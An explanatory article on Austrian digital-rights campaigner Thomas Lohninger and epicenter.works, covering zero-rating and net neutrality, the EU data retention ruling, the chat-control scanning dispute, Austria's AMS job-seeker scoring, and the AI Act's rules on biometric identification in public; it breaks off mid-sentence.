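# Thomas Lohninger and digital-rights advocacy on the EU AI Act

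## Thomas Lohninger's campaigns on net neutrality, data retention and message scanning

Thomas Lohninger is an Austrian digital-rights campaigner. Since 2014 he has directed epicenter.works, a donation-funded group in Vienna that works on surveillance, data protection and open access to the internet. One of the more recent laws his group and its allies have lobbied on is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems according to their risk and bans some uses. Their older disputes concerned internet access and stored phone records. Another, over the scanning of private messages, continues as of December 2026.

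### Career and organisations

Lohninger has a degree in cultural and social anthropology and worked for eight years as a system administrator and programmer, according to *Thomas Lohninger*, a profile from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, where he is a non-resident fellow. In 2010 he became active in the Vienna group, then called the Austrian Working Group on Data Retention (AKVorrat) after the law it wanted to overturn. Digital rights remained a hobby for him until he became a policy adviser on the EU's net neutrality law for European Digital Rights (EDRi), according to Tech Policy Press' *Thomas Lohninger*.

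epicenter.works belongs to EDRi, the Brussels association of European digital-rights groups, which has more than 50 member organisations according to the MacArthur Foundation. Lohninger joined the EDRi board in 2019 and became vice-president in 2020, but he no longer holds either post. EDRi's *Board* page listed him as vice-president in July 2022. *Thomas Lohninger*, a 2025 biography from the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, refers to his board seat in the past tense, and EDRi's board page of November 2026 no longer lists him. EDRi board members can serve at most two three-year terms, so a member who joined in 2019 would have had to leave by 2025. They sit as individuals and do not represent their organisations, so an EDRi position is not automatically Lohninger's or his group's.

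His recent appointments mostly concern digital identity. Since 2024 he has chaired the governance working group of a UN initiative on safeguards for digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which states run identity checks, payments and data exchange. TU Wien's *Thomas Lohninger* also lists seats on the European Commission's technical advisory group for eIDAS, the EU law on electronic identification, and on the jury for Germany's eIDAS wallet, a phone app with which people can prove who they are. epicenter.works campaigns against making such proof compulsory, and a recent article on its home page is titled, in translation, "Compulsory digital ID instead of child protection".

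Most of these disputes depend on how an EU regulation is made. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle on their own version. Representatives of all three then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve it. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires each state to pass its own law. Campaigners can apply pressure at any stage of this process, and afterwards when regulators write guidelines on applying the law or someone challenges it in court.

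### Net neutrality and zero-rating

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider carries all traffic on equal terms, whichever website or app it comes from. Zero-rating, which exempts selected apps from a customer's monthly data allowance, is in tension with this principle. Someone with two gigabytes a month might use WhatsApp without limit, while a rival messenger uses up the allowance. The operator makes the rival more expensive to use without blocking or slowing it.

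After the Commission proposed a new telecoms regulation in 2013, a coalition of civil-society groups campaigned as SaveTheInternet.eu to get net neutrality safeguards into it. Lohninger coordinated much of the campaign. The coalition wanted a firm rule of equal treatment, with no loopholes for price discrimination such as zero-rating or for "specialised services". Providers sell these services alongside ordinary internet access with guaranteed quality, and they could turn into paid fast lanes.

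Regulation (EU) 2015/2120, in effect since 30 April 2016, legally requires providers to treat traffic equally and gives people the right to use and provide the applications of their choice. Providers may manage traffic on technical grounds, but they may block services only to comply with other laws, protect the network's security or deal with congestion. The rules on zero-rating are a compromise. As *Zero-Rating in the EU* (Király and Schwarz, 2019) explains, a provider may not keep favoured apps running after a customer has used up the allowance, but the regulation does not explicitly ban zero-rating within the allowance.

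That left the matter to BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, whose guidelines national authorities must take into "utmost account". Its 2016 consultation drew more than 480,000 responses, many of them through SaveTheInternet.eu. In its August 2016 guidelines, BEREC told national regulators to judge zero-rating case by case, and to be warier of an offer that favours a single app than of one that covers a whole category, such as all music streaming.

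epicenter.works then set out to measure what had come of this. A team of five spent four months going through the websites of 225 mobile operators in the European Economic Area (EEA). Lohninger, Gollatz and colleagues (2019), in *The Net Neutrality Situation in the EU*, report that it found 186 offers with zero-rating or cheaper data for particular apps, spread over 28 countries. No regulator had stopped any of them on account of its commercial terms. In 124 of the 186, the operator picked the apps and gave other companies no information on how to join. Only three of the 20 most often zero-rated apps came from the EEA. In Portugal, the incumbent operator sold data for chosen apps at between a half and one seventy-seventh of the price of general data. Lohninger told the press that Portugal had "the worst net neutrality violations we have seen in Europe".

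The team also tested the offers that were officially open to any service of the right type. Posing as a small, unknown company, it wrote to the 18 contact points it could identify, and eight answered within a month. One Hungarian sign-up form accepted only Hungarian telephone numbers.

Charging differently for some traffic also raised a surveillance problem. An operator has to recognise that traffic, and many did so by reading web addresses or domain names from their customers' connections. This requires deep packet inspection, which looks beyond a data packet's addressing information to its contents. The pricing schemes therefore led operators to inspect every connection their customers made. Lohninger and colleagues doubted that customers' consent could justify this, because the people those customers communicated with had not consented.

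The study's claim about prices made headlines. Between 2015 and 2016, mobile data prices rose by 2 per cent in countries that had had zero-rating in both of the preceding years studied, and fell by 8 per cent in countries that had had it in neither. This is weaker evidence than the survey of offers. The study itself assumes that zero-rating is more attractive where data is expensive, so the causation could run the other way. A repeat for the following year gave no significant result until Finland was left out, where unlimited plans make a price per gigabyte hard to calculate. Without Finland, prices rose by 1 per cent where zero-rating had newly arrived and fell by 10 per cent where there was none. EDRi disclosed that Mozilla and the Austrian Chamber of Labour supported the study.

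Operators answered that they were giving customers what they wanted. When the developer of a chat app complained to the Belgian regulator that Proximus zero-rated WhatsApp, Proximus replied that its selection followed consumer preferences and that customers could still use other apps. The regulator dismissed the complaint. Supporters of zero-rating also argue that it lets people use more data and gives operators another way to compete.

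They got some support from Austria's telecoms regulator. Király and Schwarz, who worked there, studied epicenter.works' question using richer data on more than 11,000 tariffs from 53 operators in 15 EU countries between 2015 and 2018. Tariffs that included zero-rating came on average with more data and a lower price per gigabyte, while the monthly fee showed no consistent difference. But the results varied a lot by country. Zero-rated tariffs had more data than others in France and the Netherlands and less in Poland, and neither the number of operators nor the usual size of data allowances explained why. The two studies also compare different things. If zero-rating weakened competition across a whole market and made every tariff more expensive, a comparison of tariffs with and without it would largely miss the effect. Neither study seems to establish a general effect on prices in either direction.

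Judges and regulators later gave the campaigners the restrictions on zero-rating that lawmakers had not given them in 2015. In September 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU held that zero-rating offers by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in Germany breached the equal-treatment rule because they distinguished between kinds of traffic for commercial reasons. BEREC revised its guidelines in June 2022. They now treat any differentiated pricing that is not "application-agnostic" as inadmissible, as van Schewick (2022), a law professor at Stanford, pointed out. Operators can still offer hours in which data is free for every app.

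In January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, which would fold the open-internet regulation into one general telecoms law. Lohninger's group had criticised national regulators for enforcing the rules unevenly, but he was also wary of fixing this with a pan-European regulator. Stanford CIS quotes him as saying that such a regulator, proposed in an earlier plan, would be "the prime target of every telecom lobbyist on the continent".

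### Data retention

The Vienna group took its first name from Directive 2006/24/EC. The directive obliged member states to make telephone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' communications for between six months and two years, so that police could consult them in cases of serious crime. The records showed who had called, texted or emailed whom, when and for how long, and roughly where a mobile phone had been, but not the content. Austria's version, in force from April 2012, set the period at six months.

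Supporters of data retention argue that investigators cannot know in advance whose records they will need, and that by the time they have a suspect, the records of that person's contacts before the crime may be gone. Opponents object that storage must therefore cover everybody, when there is no reason to suspect nearly all of them. Such records can reveal sensitive information even without the content of communications, for instance when they show a call to a crisis line or a civil servant's contact with a journalist.

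AKVorrat organised a mass complaint to the Austrian Constitutional Court, which more than 11,000 people joined. The government of the province of Carinthia and a private applicant, Michael Seitlinger, brought separate cases. The Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice considered the question together with an Irish case that Digital Rights Ireland had started, and declared the directive invalid on 8 April 2014.

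They accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that stored records could help, but objected that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary. It covered all means of electronic communication and all users, including people whom no evidence linked, even remotely, to serious crime, and it made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy. It set no objective criterion to limit the authorities' access and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. It also did not say how states should choose a retention period between six months and two years, or protect the data well enough against abuse. On 27 June 2014 the Austrian Constitutional Court struck down the national provisions as a disproportionate interference with the rights to data protection and private life.

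Lohninger became the group's director in the same year. The mass complaint was a collective effort, and Christof Tschohl was the first-named applicant. According to Stanford CIS, Lohninger's own work on the subject included methods for evaluating a "surveillance footprint", meaning the danger that surveillance poses to fundamental rights.

In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed general storage for limited periods where a state faces a serious threat to its national security. But the 2014 ruling had turned a vague unease about such storage into a test that courts could apply. If a measure covers everybody, there has to be some connection between those people and the crime it is meant to fight. Campaigners raised the same objection to measures without that connection in Reclaim Your Face, the later campaign for a ban on biometric identification in public, and in the dispute over scanning private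 messages.

### Message scanning

In 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal "chat control". The original draft would have let authorities order providers to search users' messages, including encrypted ones.

Such a search can look for known images, unknown images or grooming. Known images are the easiest to find. The provider computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each picture and compares it with the hashes of abuse images that investigators have already confirmed. Finding unknown images requires a machine-learning model, trained on examples, that estimates whether a picture shows abuse. To detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online with sexual intent, software has to analyze the meaning of a conversation.

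End-to-end encryption hinders all of these. Only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read a message, so the provider cannot check its content. Most email services do not use such encryption, as the Max Planck Society's *More monitoring, but not more protection* explains, so scanning chats differs technically from scanning email. To scan an encrypted chat, software would have to check the content on the user's phone before encryption, a method known as client-side scanning. Opponents cited in heise online's *Missing Link* argue that once such a scanner is on every device, governments could extend it to other content.

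Even a fingerprint comparison can occasionally flag a legitimate picture, and models that judge new pictures or conversations make more mistakes. For grooming, bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, cites a best case of 92 per cent correct classifications. The share of false alarms also depends on how rare grooming is. For illustration, if software with this accuracy checked ten million chats, of which one in 10,000 involved grooming, it would catch 920 of the 1,000 real cases. It would also flag some 800,000 innocent conversations, so only about one flagged chat in 870 would involve grooming. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one innocent chat in a thousand, it would raise almost eleven false alarms for every real case it caught.

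The Internet Policy Review article *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* grants that better models and more human review would reduce the problem, but it attributes the large number of false alarms to the decision to scan everyone. A search limited to suspects covers a group in which real cases are far more common. The objection to monitoring people who are not under suspicion is therefore partly practical, because such monitoring can overwhelm investigators with reports about innocent people.

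The legal objection to message scanning closely follows the data retention judgment. The German Bar Association and the group Digitale Gesellschaft have pressed it in the current negotiations; the statements here are theirs, not Lohninger's. Stefan von Raumer, the Bar Association's president, argued that scanning without suspicion does not become lawful because companies do it voluntarily (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). He would allow searches only for known material and against identified individuals, on concrete suspicion and with a judge's order.

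Child-protection organisations see a large gap in that. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that works against abuse images online, says that matching known images is effective, already in use and protective of privacy. Eurochild, a children's rights network, has circulated a joint statement by child-protection advocates calling for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection that includes grooming. The anoni.net community's *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) sets out both positions, along with a leaked German diplomatic cable in which Spain's representative mentions that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. A targeted search poses a difficulty for the campaigners because it requires a suspect, and police may first identify one through a hit from a general scan. But matching against a list of known images cannot reveal new abuse, and the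 tools that can detect it are less reliable. The whole argument about proportionality depends on how many additional children those tools would help, and the negotiators do not appear to have a settled answer.

For now, providers may voluntarily scan unencrypted messages, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The anoni.net community (2026) notes in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* that the legal basis is an interim regulation of July 2026, valid until 3 April 2028, which expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communication. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Rudl (2026) reported on 26 November in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament wants to replace it with compulsory searches aimed at suspects and insists on a judge's permission. A sixth round of trilogue talks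 in late September had ended without agreement on this point.

By late November negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent rules too, but a document leaked on 1 December put that in doubt. According to Reuter, Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, and the Bar Association fears that this would open the way to client-side scanning. Negotiators are also discussing a deal that would combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called this "ridiculous" because the question had been whether to choose mass surveillance or the other measures, and the deal would include both. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged the EU in an open letter to abandon scanning without suspicion, according to *EU Governments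 to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a page by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal. The next trilogue is due on 8 December 2026.

### The job centre's algorithm

epicenter.works also campaigned against a scoring system at the AMS, Austria's public employment service. The software sorted job seekers into people with high, medium and low chances on the labour market, and the category determined which support they could get. In August 2020 the data protection authority ruled against the system, and a dispute of more than five years followed. It turned largely on whether the AMS's advisers made the decisions themselves or merely signed off what the software had calculated. The Federal Administrative Court found that they interviewed each person first and could correct the score, as PPC Land reported, and on 1 September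 2025 it held that the system did not breach the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The AMS could do little with its victory. It had already had to delete the system's data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* described the project as definitively dead.

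## The campaign for a ban on biometric identification in public, 2020 to 2023

In November 2020 European digital-rights groups began campaigning for an EU ban on camera systems that compare every passing face in public places with a police list, and epicenter.works joined their coalition. The Court of Justice had rejected data retention in 2014 partly because it covered everybody, including people with no link to serious crime, and the same objection applies to these camera systems.

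### How remote biometric identification works

Remote biometric identification means identifying people, usually from a distance, by comparing their bodily data with a database. They do not actively take part and often do not know it is happening. Faces are the usual example, but epicenter.works' *Keine Echtzeit-Überwachung durch KI im öffentlichen Raum*, a position paper against real-time surveillance, also mentions body shape and patterns of movement.

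Facial recognition begins when a camera films a street or a station entrance and software picks out each face. The software turns every face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two different people. It then compares the template with those on a watchlist, for instance of suspects or missing persons, and calculates a similarity score for each pair. If a score exceeds a threshold the operator has set, the system raises an alert. An officer can then look at both pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

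A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts for strangers who resemble people on the list, but it misses more of the wanted people whose faces are badly lit or half turned away.

Real-time biometric identification uses live images, while the person is still nearby. In retrospective identification, the police search stored footage, as they did after the G20 summit in Hamburg. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's presentation to member states, describes live use as particularly intrusive because it creates a constant feeling of surveillance and has an immediate impact. It also leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result. Retrospective use allows more time for checks, but the police can look for anyone in the footage, including people who attended a demonstration months earlier.

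The campaigners did not ask for a ban on unlocking a phone with one's face. In that case, the phone compares one face with one stored template, and the owner takes part knowingly.

### Reclaim Your Face and its citizens' initiative

Twelve groups founded the Reclaim Your Face campaign, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice by the American privacy organisation EPIC. EDRi led the coalition. The campaign's *How do we make a change?* lists epicenter.works as one of 22 organisations leading the movement, followed by a longer list of partners.

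Campaigners wanted to end "biometric mass surveillance", a term that the AI Act does not define. EDRi's Ella Jakubowska explains it in Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) as using people's biometric data to surveil them in an untargeted or arbitrarily targeted way. People could still disagree about when a search for a named suspect becomes arbitrary, since the software has to examine everyone else's face to find that suspect.

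The coalition's main public tool was a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition to the Commission. If a million EU citizens sign, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, the Commission must meet the organisers and explain publicly why it will or will not act, but it does not have to propose a law. Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021) gives the collection period as 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022.

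The initiative collected 78,092 signatures, less than 8 per cent of what it needed. In its closing account, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), Reclaim Your Face points out that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media. The campaign refused to use such advertising on privacy grounds, and it was also collecting signatures during a pandemic. These factors may explain part of the shortfall, but hardly all of it. Almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany alone.

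The petition did help the groups get politicians' attention. They used it to approach MEPs before the Commission had published its draft. The closing account also lists national successes, including in Portugal, where the government withdrew a bill on video surveillance and facial recognition, and in Germany, where the new coalition government promised in November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public. The account describes national campaigns in six countries, but none in Austria. epicenter.works' documented contribution was mainly to the coalition's joint statements to lawmakers.

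### The Commission's 2021 proposal

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. On the eve of publication, 40 MEPs had called for a ban on facial recognition and other biometrics in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*. The proposal included a narrow ban, which covered only systems that identified people remotely, in real time, in a physical space open to the public and for law enforcement. The ban applied only to the use of these systems, so companies could still sell them.

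Retrospective identification therefore remained legal, and so did live identification by private companies. Gross gave the example of Brøndby, a Danish football club that had been checking faces outside its stadium since 2019 to keep out banned fans. The draft would have classed such systems as high-risk and required them to pass an outside assessment before use. Data protection law would still have applied.

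Even the police could use live identification for three purposes. The first was to search for specific potential victims of crime, such as a kidnapped child. The second was to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. Gross gave the example of credible indications of an attack at a football match, where the system would run at strategic places for some hours beforehand. The third was to look for suspects and perpetrators of offences listed in the EU's arrest-warrant law that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The example given was a wanted murderer on the train from Madrid to Barcelona, but the list also includes fraud and corruption.

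Each member state could decide whether to allow any of this. A state that did had to pass its own detailed rules, and the police needed prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In urgent cases they could obtain it afterwards.

Gross called these exceptions "narrow", but Ni Loideain (2021) described the permitted aims as "broadly defined" and concluded that the draft did not ban police use of live facial recognition. In *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public, in any context, and warned of "the end of anonymity in those places".

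Some critics thought that a ban with exceptions could be worse than none. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, argued in an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute that the Act might reduce existing protection, because it aimed at uniform rules across the EU and left large areas out (Biometric Update, *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation*). EDRi feared that the text would become a blueprint for the surveillance it was supposed to prevent. Gross noted that the exceptions authorised nothing until national law put them into effect. The political worry remains, though, because a government that wanted live facial recognition could now cite an EU law setting out when it was acceptable.

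### From joint statements to Parliament's vote

In October 2021 Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public. The following month 115 organisations published a joint statement on the whole AI Act. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists epicenter.works as one of the statement's ten drafters and as a signatory. This is the clearest evidence of the group's part in the campaign.

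The full text, reproduced in Statewatch's *EU*, calls for the ban to cover all actors, not just the police, and retrospective as well as live identification. It also calls for removing all the exceptions and banning the sale of systems that could foreseeably be used in prohibited ways. Statewatch noted at the time that interior ministries instead wanted to let private companies run such systems for the police.

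In May 2022, 53 organisations put much the same demands to MEPs in ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022). EDRi signed it, but epicenter.works did not. Under the letter's proposed test, use is "remote" if a camera is installed at a distance from which it can scan several people and could identify some of them without their knowledge, even if there is a warning sign. Later that month both MEPs in charge of the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, supported a ban, and Tudorache promised amendments. Reclaim Your Face credits this to its meetings, its letter and its newspaper articles. The campaign probably helped, but Parliament had already taken a similar position the previous autumn.

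The member states were harder to persuade. In a letter of 8 November 2022, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces*, 24 groups reminded the German government of its coalition promise. They objected that the Council's draft still covered only live use by the police, kept a list of exceptions, and exempted anything a state did in the name of national security. epicenter.works published the German version on its website. The Council nevertheless agreed on its common position on 6 December.

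Parliament moved towards the campaigners' position. Two committees voted on 11 May 2023 to add real-time identification in public to the list of banned practices. Negotiators from all seven political groups had already agreed the deal, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). On 14 June the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023) reports. The position removed all three exceptions for real-time identification, but still let the police search stored footage with a judge's approval when prosecuting serious crime.

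MEPs also voted to ban the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. According to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023), they rejected a ban on automated behavioural surveillance, which is meant to detect unusual conduct instead of particular people, by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions.

In September 2023, during the trilogue, epicenter.works signed another joint statement, published in German as *An die EU-Gesetzgeber:innen*. The signatories again demanded a complete ban on live and retrospective identification, this time naming border areas and the surroundings of deportation centres. They also asked lawmakers to reject the Council's exemption for national security. No statement by Lohninger himself on the proposed ban is known from these years, so these positions can be attributed only to epicenter.works and its allies.

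### The arguments for and against a full ban

The case for a full ban starts with the fact that facial recognition systems scan everyone in view. To rule out a passer-by, the software must first make a template of that person's face and compare it with the watchlist. epicenter.works argues that even a system reserved for the most serious crimes therefore covers everyone, whether or not they behave suspiciously.

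Supporters of narrow use reply that the scan can be brief and local. A judge might approve a few hours at one station, and the system could delete every template that does not match. The German state of Hesse planned a different limit, under which officers could start face recognition only after software had flagged conspicuous behaviour, Trautmann reported in *Mehr Sicherheit mit KI-Gesichtserkennung?* in the Austrian daily Kurier in December 2024. This would reduce how many faces the police compare with their database, but the software would still have to watch how everybody behaves. Time limits and deletion reduce the intrusion, but it still affects people who have not been connected to a crime.

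Campaigners also argue that people who feel watched stay away from protests. Their letter to MEPs cites Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, where the mere fear of facial recognition had sometimes suppressed protest. The Commission partly accepted the point when it cited the constant feeling of surveillance to justify its own ban. Supporters of the ban's three exceptions can point out that none covered monitoring a demonstration as such, and that a judge or an independent authority would usually have had to approve each use beforehand.

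That safeguard reassures people only if they know when the cameras are comparing faces. Xabier Lareo of the EDPS doubted that the police could tell them, since visitors to a city will not read a particular website before they arrive. Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* quotes him as calling such transparency problems "most likely impossible to solve". The safeguards also do not help much if the government is hostile to the protest. In 2025 AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* called on the Commission to investigate Hungary over face recognition at Budapest Pride. Still, the joint statements do not measure how many people stay at home, and the size of the effect in a country with working courts remains uncertain.

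In 2017 and 2018 German police tested face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Trautmann gives a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent. With 179,000 travellers a day, a system with those rates would raise about 179 false alerts. If ten wanted people passed through, it would find eight of them, so only 8 of the day's 187 alerts, or roughly one in 23, would be right. If only one wanted person passed through, fewer than one alert in 200 would be right.

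The police can answer that an alert does not automatically lead to an arrest. An officer who compares the two pictures should dismiss many of the 179 false alerts before stopping anyone, and checking all 187 alerts may be worthwhile if they lead to a murderer. But someone has to compare the pictures while the person is walking away, and Gross described this lack of time for checks. Officers can also trust a match too much. epicenter.works cites a man who spent two months in a Serbian prison after a false match.

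An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. If software wrongly flagged one group five times as often as the average traveller, and that group made up a tenth of all travellers, its members would receive half of the false alerts. epicenter.works says that biometric systems often discriminate against marginalised groups. In a companion article to Trautmann's, Stephanie Angerer reported Lohninger's view that the software Austrian police use to search stored pictures is a massive interference with fundamental rights and that such an algorithm can encourage discrimination. A spokesman for Austria's Federal Criminal Police Office told the paper that the police go through the process individually in every case. This may catch some mistakes, but officers still see only the pictures the software selects.

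The last argument concerns the exceptions. To find a kidnapped child within minutes, the police need cameras, software and a database in place before the kidnapping. Lareo warned that once this infrastructure exists, authorities will find further uses for it. Supporters answer that the law can restrict each use, as it does with phone tapping, which police may use only with permission. How well this works depends on whether lawmakers keep the restrictions. In 2024, Germany's then interior minister, Nancy Faeser, was already considering letting police compare faces with all publicly visible photos on the internet. Hesse has since introduced live identification around Frankfurt's main station. Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues cite this in their motion for a clear ban, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*.

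The Südkreuz figures are a poor guide to newer systems, and accuracy greatly affects the calculation. A hypothetical system that found 99 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flagged one passer-by in 100,000 would produce about ten correct alerts and two false ones a day at the same station. A hundred equally busy stations would again produce about 179 false alerts a day, but most alerts would be right. Actual rates depend on the threshold, the lighting and the length of the watchlist, so a result from one site does not apply to another.

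Better accuracy would therefore weaken the argument from errors considerably, and it could also narrow the differences between groups. But the software would still scan everyone, and the exceptions would still require the infrastructure. Protesters could even be worse off, since a more accurate system is more likely to recognise them. This is why Amnesty International (2023) holds that no technical fix can make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law, and why Lareo wanted to settle whether it is necessary and proportionate before discussing how well it works. Supporters of narrow use can accept that order and still disagree. They can argue that if a judge may approve the search of a house, a judge should also be able to approve six hours of face matching at one station to find a kidnapped child. The campaigners have to reply that a house search affects one household,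 while face matching at a station searches everyone who catches a train there.

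## The December 2023 deal and the final text of the AI Act

Parliament entered the final trilogue wanting a complete ban on live biometric identification in public, while the Council wanted the police to keep it for certain purposes. Under the compromise of 8 December 2023, the police may use live identification in only three situations. Retrospective identification remains legal, and the finished text lacks some of the limits that negotiators had announced for it.

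### What the member states wanted

The final talks began with a dispute over large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, for which France, Germany and Italy wanted fewer rules. Some observers feared that the whole law would fail over this. Henning reports in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the negotiators apparently settled the dispute at their first meeting and then turned to the bans and the exemptions for security agencies. The site also published the list of changes that the Council had proposed.

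The Council wanted to treat retrospective identification only as a high-risk use. The police could then have searched stored footage without the judge's approval that Parliament had demanded, as long as they told the authorities they were using such a system. The Council also wanted to ban emotion recognition only at work and in education. Software that sorts people by ethnicity, political opinion, religion or sexual orientation would have been legal wherever the characteristic had a direct link to a specific crime or threat.

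Parliament was divided. Henning, citing the news site Euractiv, writes that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two lead negotiators, supported the Council's demands for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party was in government in Spain. Spain chaired the Council and wanted to finish the law. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator, resisted, and Parliament eventually answered with its own list, with more bans.

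Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes how the European Clearing Board, a little-known body of national police officials, also worked extensively to weaken the safeguards. Police forces have since claimed credit for many of the exemptions.

The Council got its rule on emotion recognition almost word for word. The outcome on sorting people by biometric data is less clear. Early reports suggested that Parliament had won, and Article 5(1)(g) of the adopted text, reproduced in AGORA's database as *EU AI Act* (2024), does ban the practice. But the same provision exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face concluded in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*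 that the police could still sort people in CCTV footage by skin colour. The wording allows that reading, although a court could instead limit the exemption to organising image collections that the police already hold.

### From the announcement to the written text

Negotiators reached the deal after more than 36 hours of talks. Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, announced "narrow exceptions" for police use of biometric identification, subject to prior approval from a judge and limited to strictly defined lists of crimes. Police would use retrospective identification only in targeted searches for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. Tudorache said the Act offered strong safeguards against public authorities' abuse of technology, and Benifei credited the result to Parliament's resilience.

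In EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the next day, Sarah Chander called the deal "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". EDRi listed the limit on retrospective identification among the deal's contents, but warned that nobody had yet defined a "serious" crime.

After a political deal like this settles the main points, experts from the three institutions write the legal wording. The full draft that the Council had by 22 December no longer contained the limit to serious crime. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had followed the law for her political group, called the result an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that she blamed the Spanish presidency for a text that no longer matched the agreement on crucial points, which she found "unspeakable". According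 to Reclaim Your Face, Spain's representatives had promised that nothing substantive would change after 8 December. The coalition blames pressure from national governments, reportedly led by France, which was preparing for the Paris Olympics.

The limit described in the press release is missing from the adopted Act. It is less clear whether Spain broke an agreement, because there was no finished legal text on 8 December and the press release was Parliament's own summary. Reclaim Your Face describes a limit to serious cross-border crimes, while the press release mentions only serious crime. Parliament could still have rejected the text, but it approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The law entered into force on 1 August.

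Lohninger does not appear to have commented publicly on the deal himself. The Austrian views below are those of epicenter.works.

### The adopted rules on real-time identification

Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Privatsphäre verteidigen* (2024), epicenter.works' position paper against real-time surveillance, cites it as Article 5(1)(d), its number in the Commission's proposal.

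The Act keeps the three exceptions from the Commission's draft, with some changes, and they apply only where strictly necessary. The exception for victim searches now covers only victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, but it also allows the police to look for missing persons. The exception for imminent threats to life or safety remains, and a terrorist threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. The exception for suspect searches applies only to listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three.

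Annex II of the Act lists these offences, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) reproduces the list. They are terrorism, human trafficking, sexual exploitation of children, murder and grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping and hostage-taking, organised or armed robbery, sabotage, environmental crime, seizure of aircraft or ships, crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, trafficking in drugs, weapons, nuclear material or human organs, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of these. The list omits fraud and corruption, which the Commission's draft had covered.

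As in the draft, the police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it. That law must specify which purposes and offences qualify and how the police apply for permission, and it can include stricter conditions.

Suppose a state has passed such a law and its police believe that a kidnapper will pass through a particular station. The police must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent administrative authority must then find that objective evidence or clear indications show the search to be necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and targets are limited to what is strictly necessary. The police must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects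 based only on an alert from the system.

In an urgent case the police can start scanning without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so a scan that begins on Friday evening could run through the weekend before a judge decides.

The negotiators' best defence is a comparison with what the Council had asked for. The adopted text is stricter in several places, but not in all:

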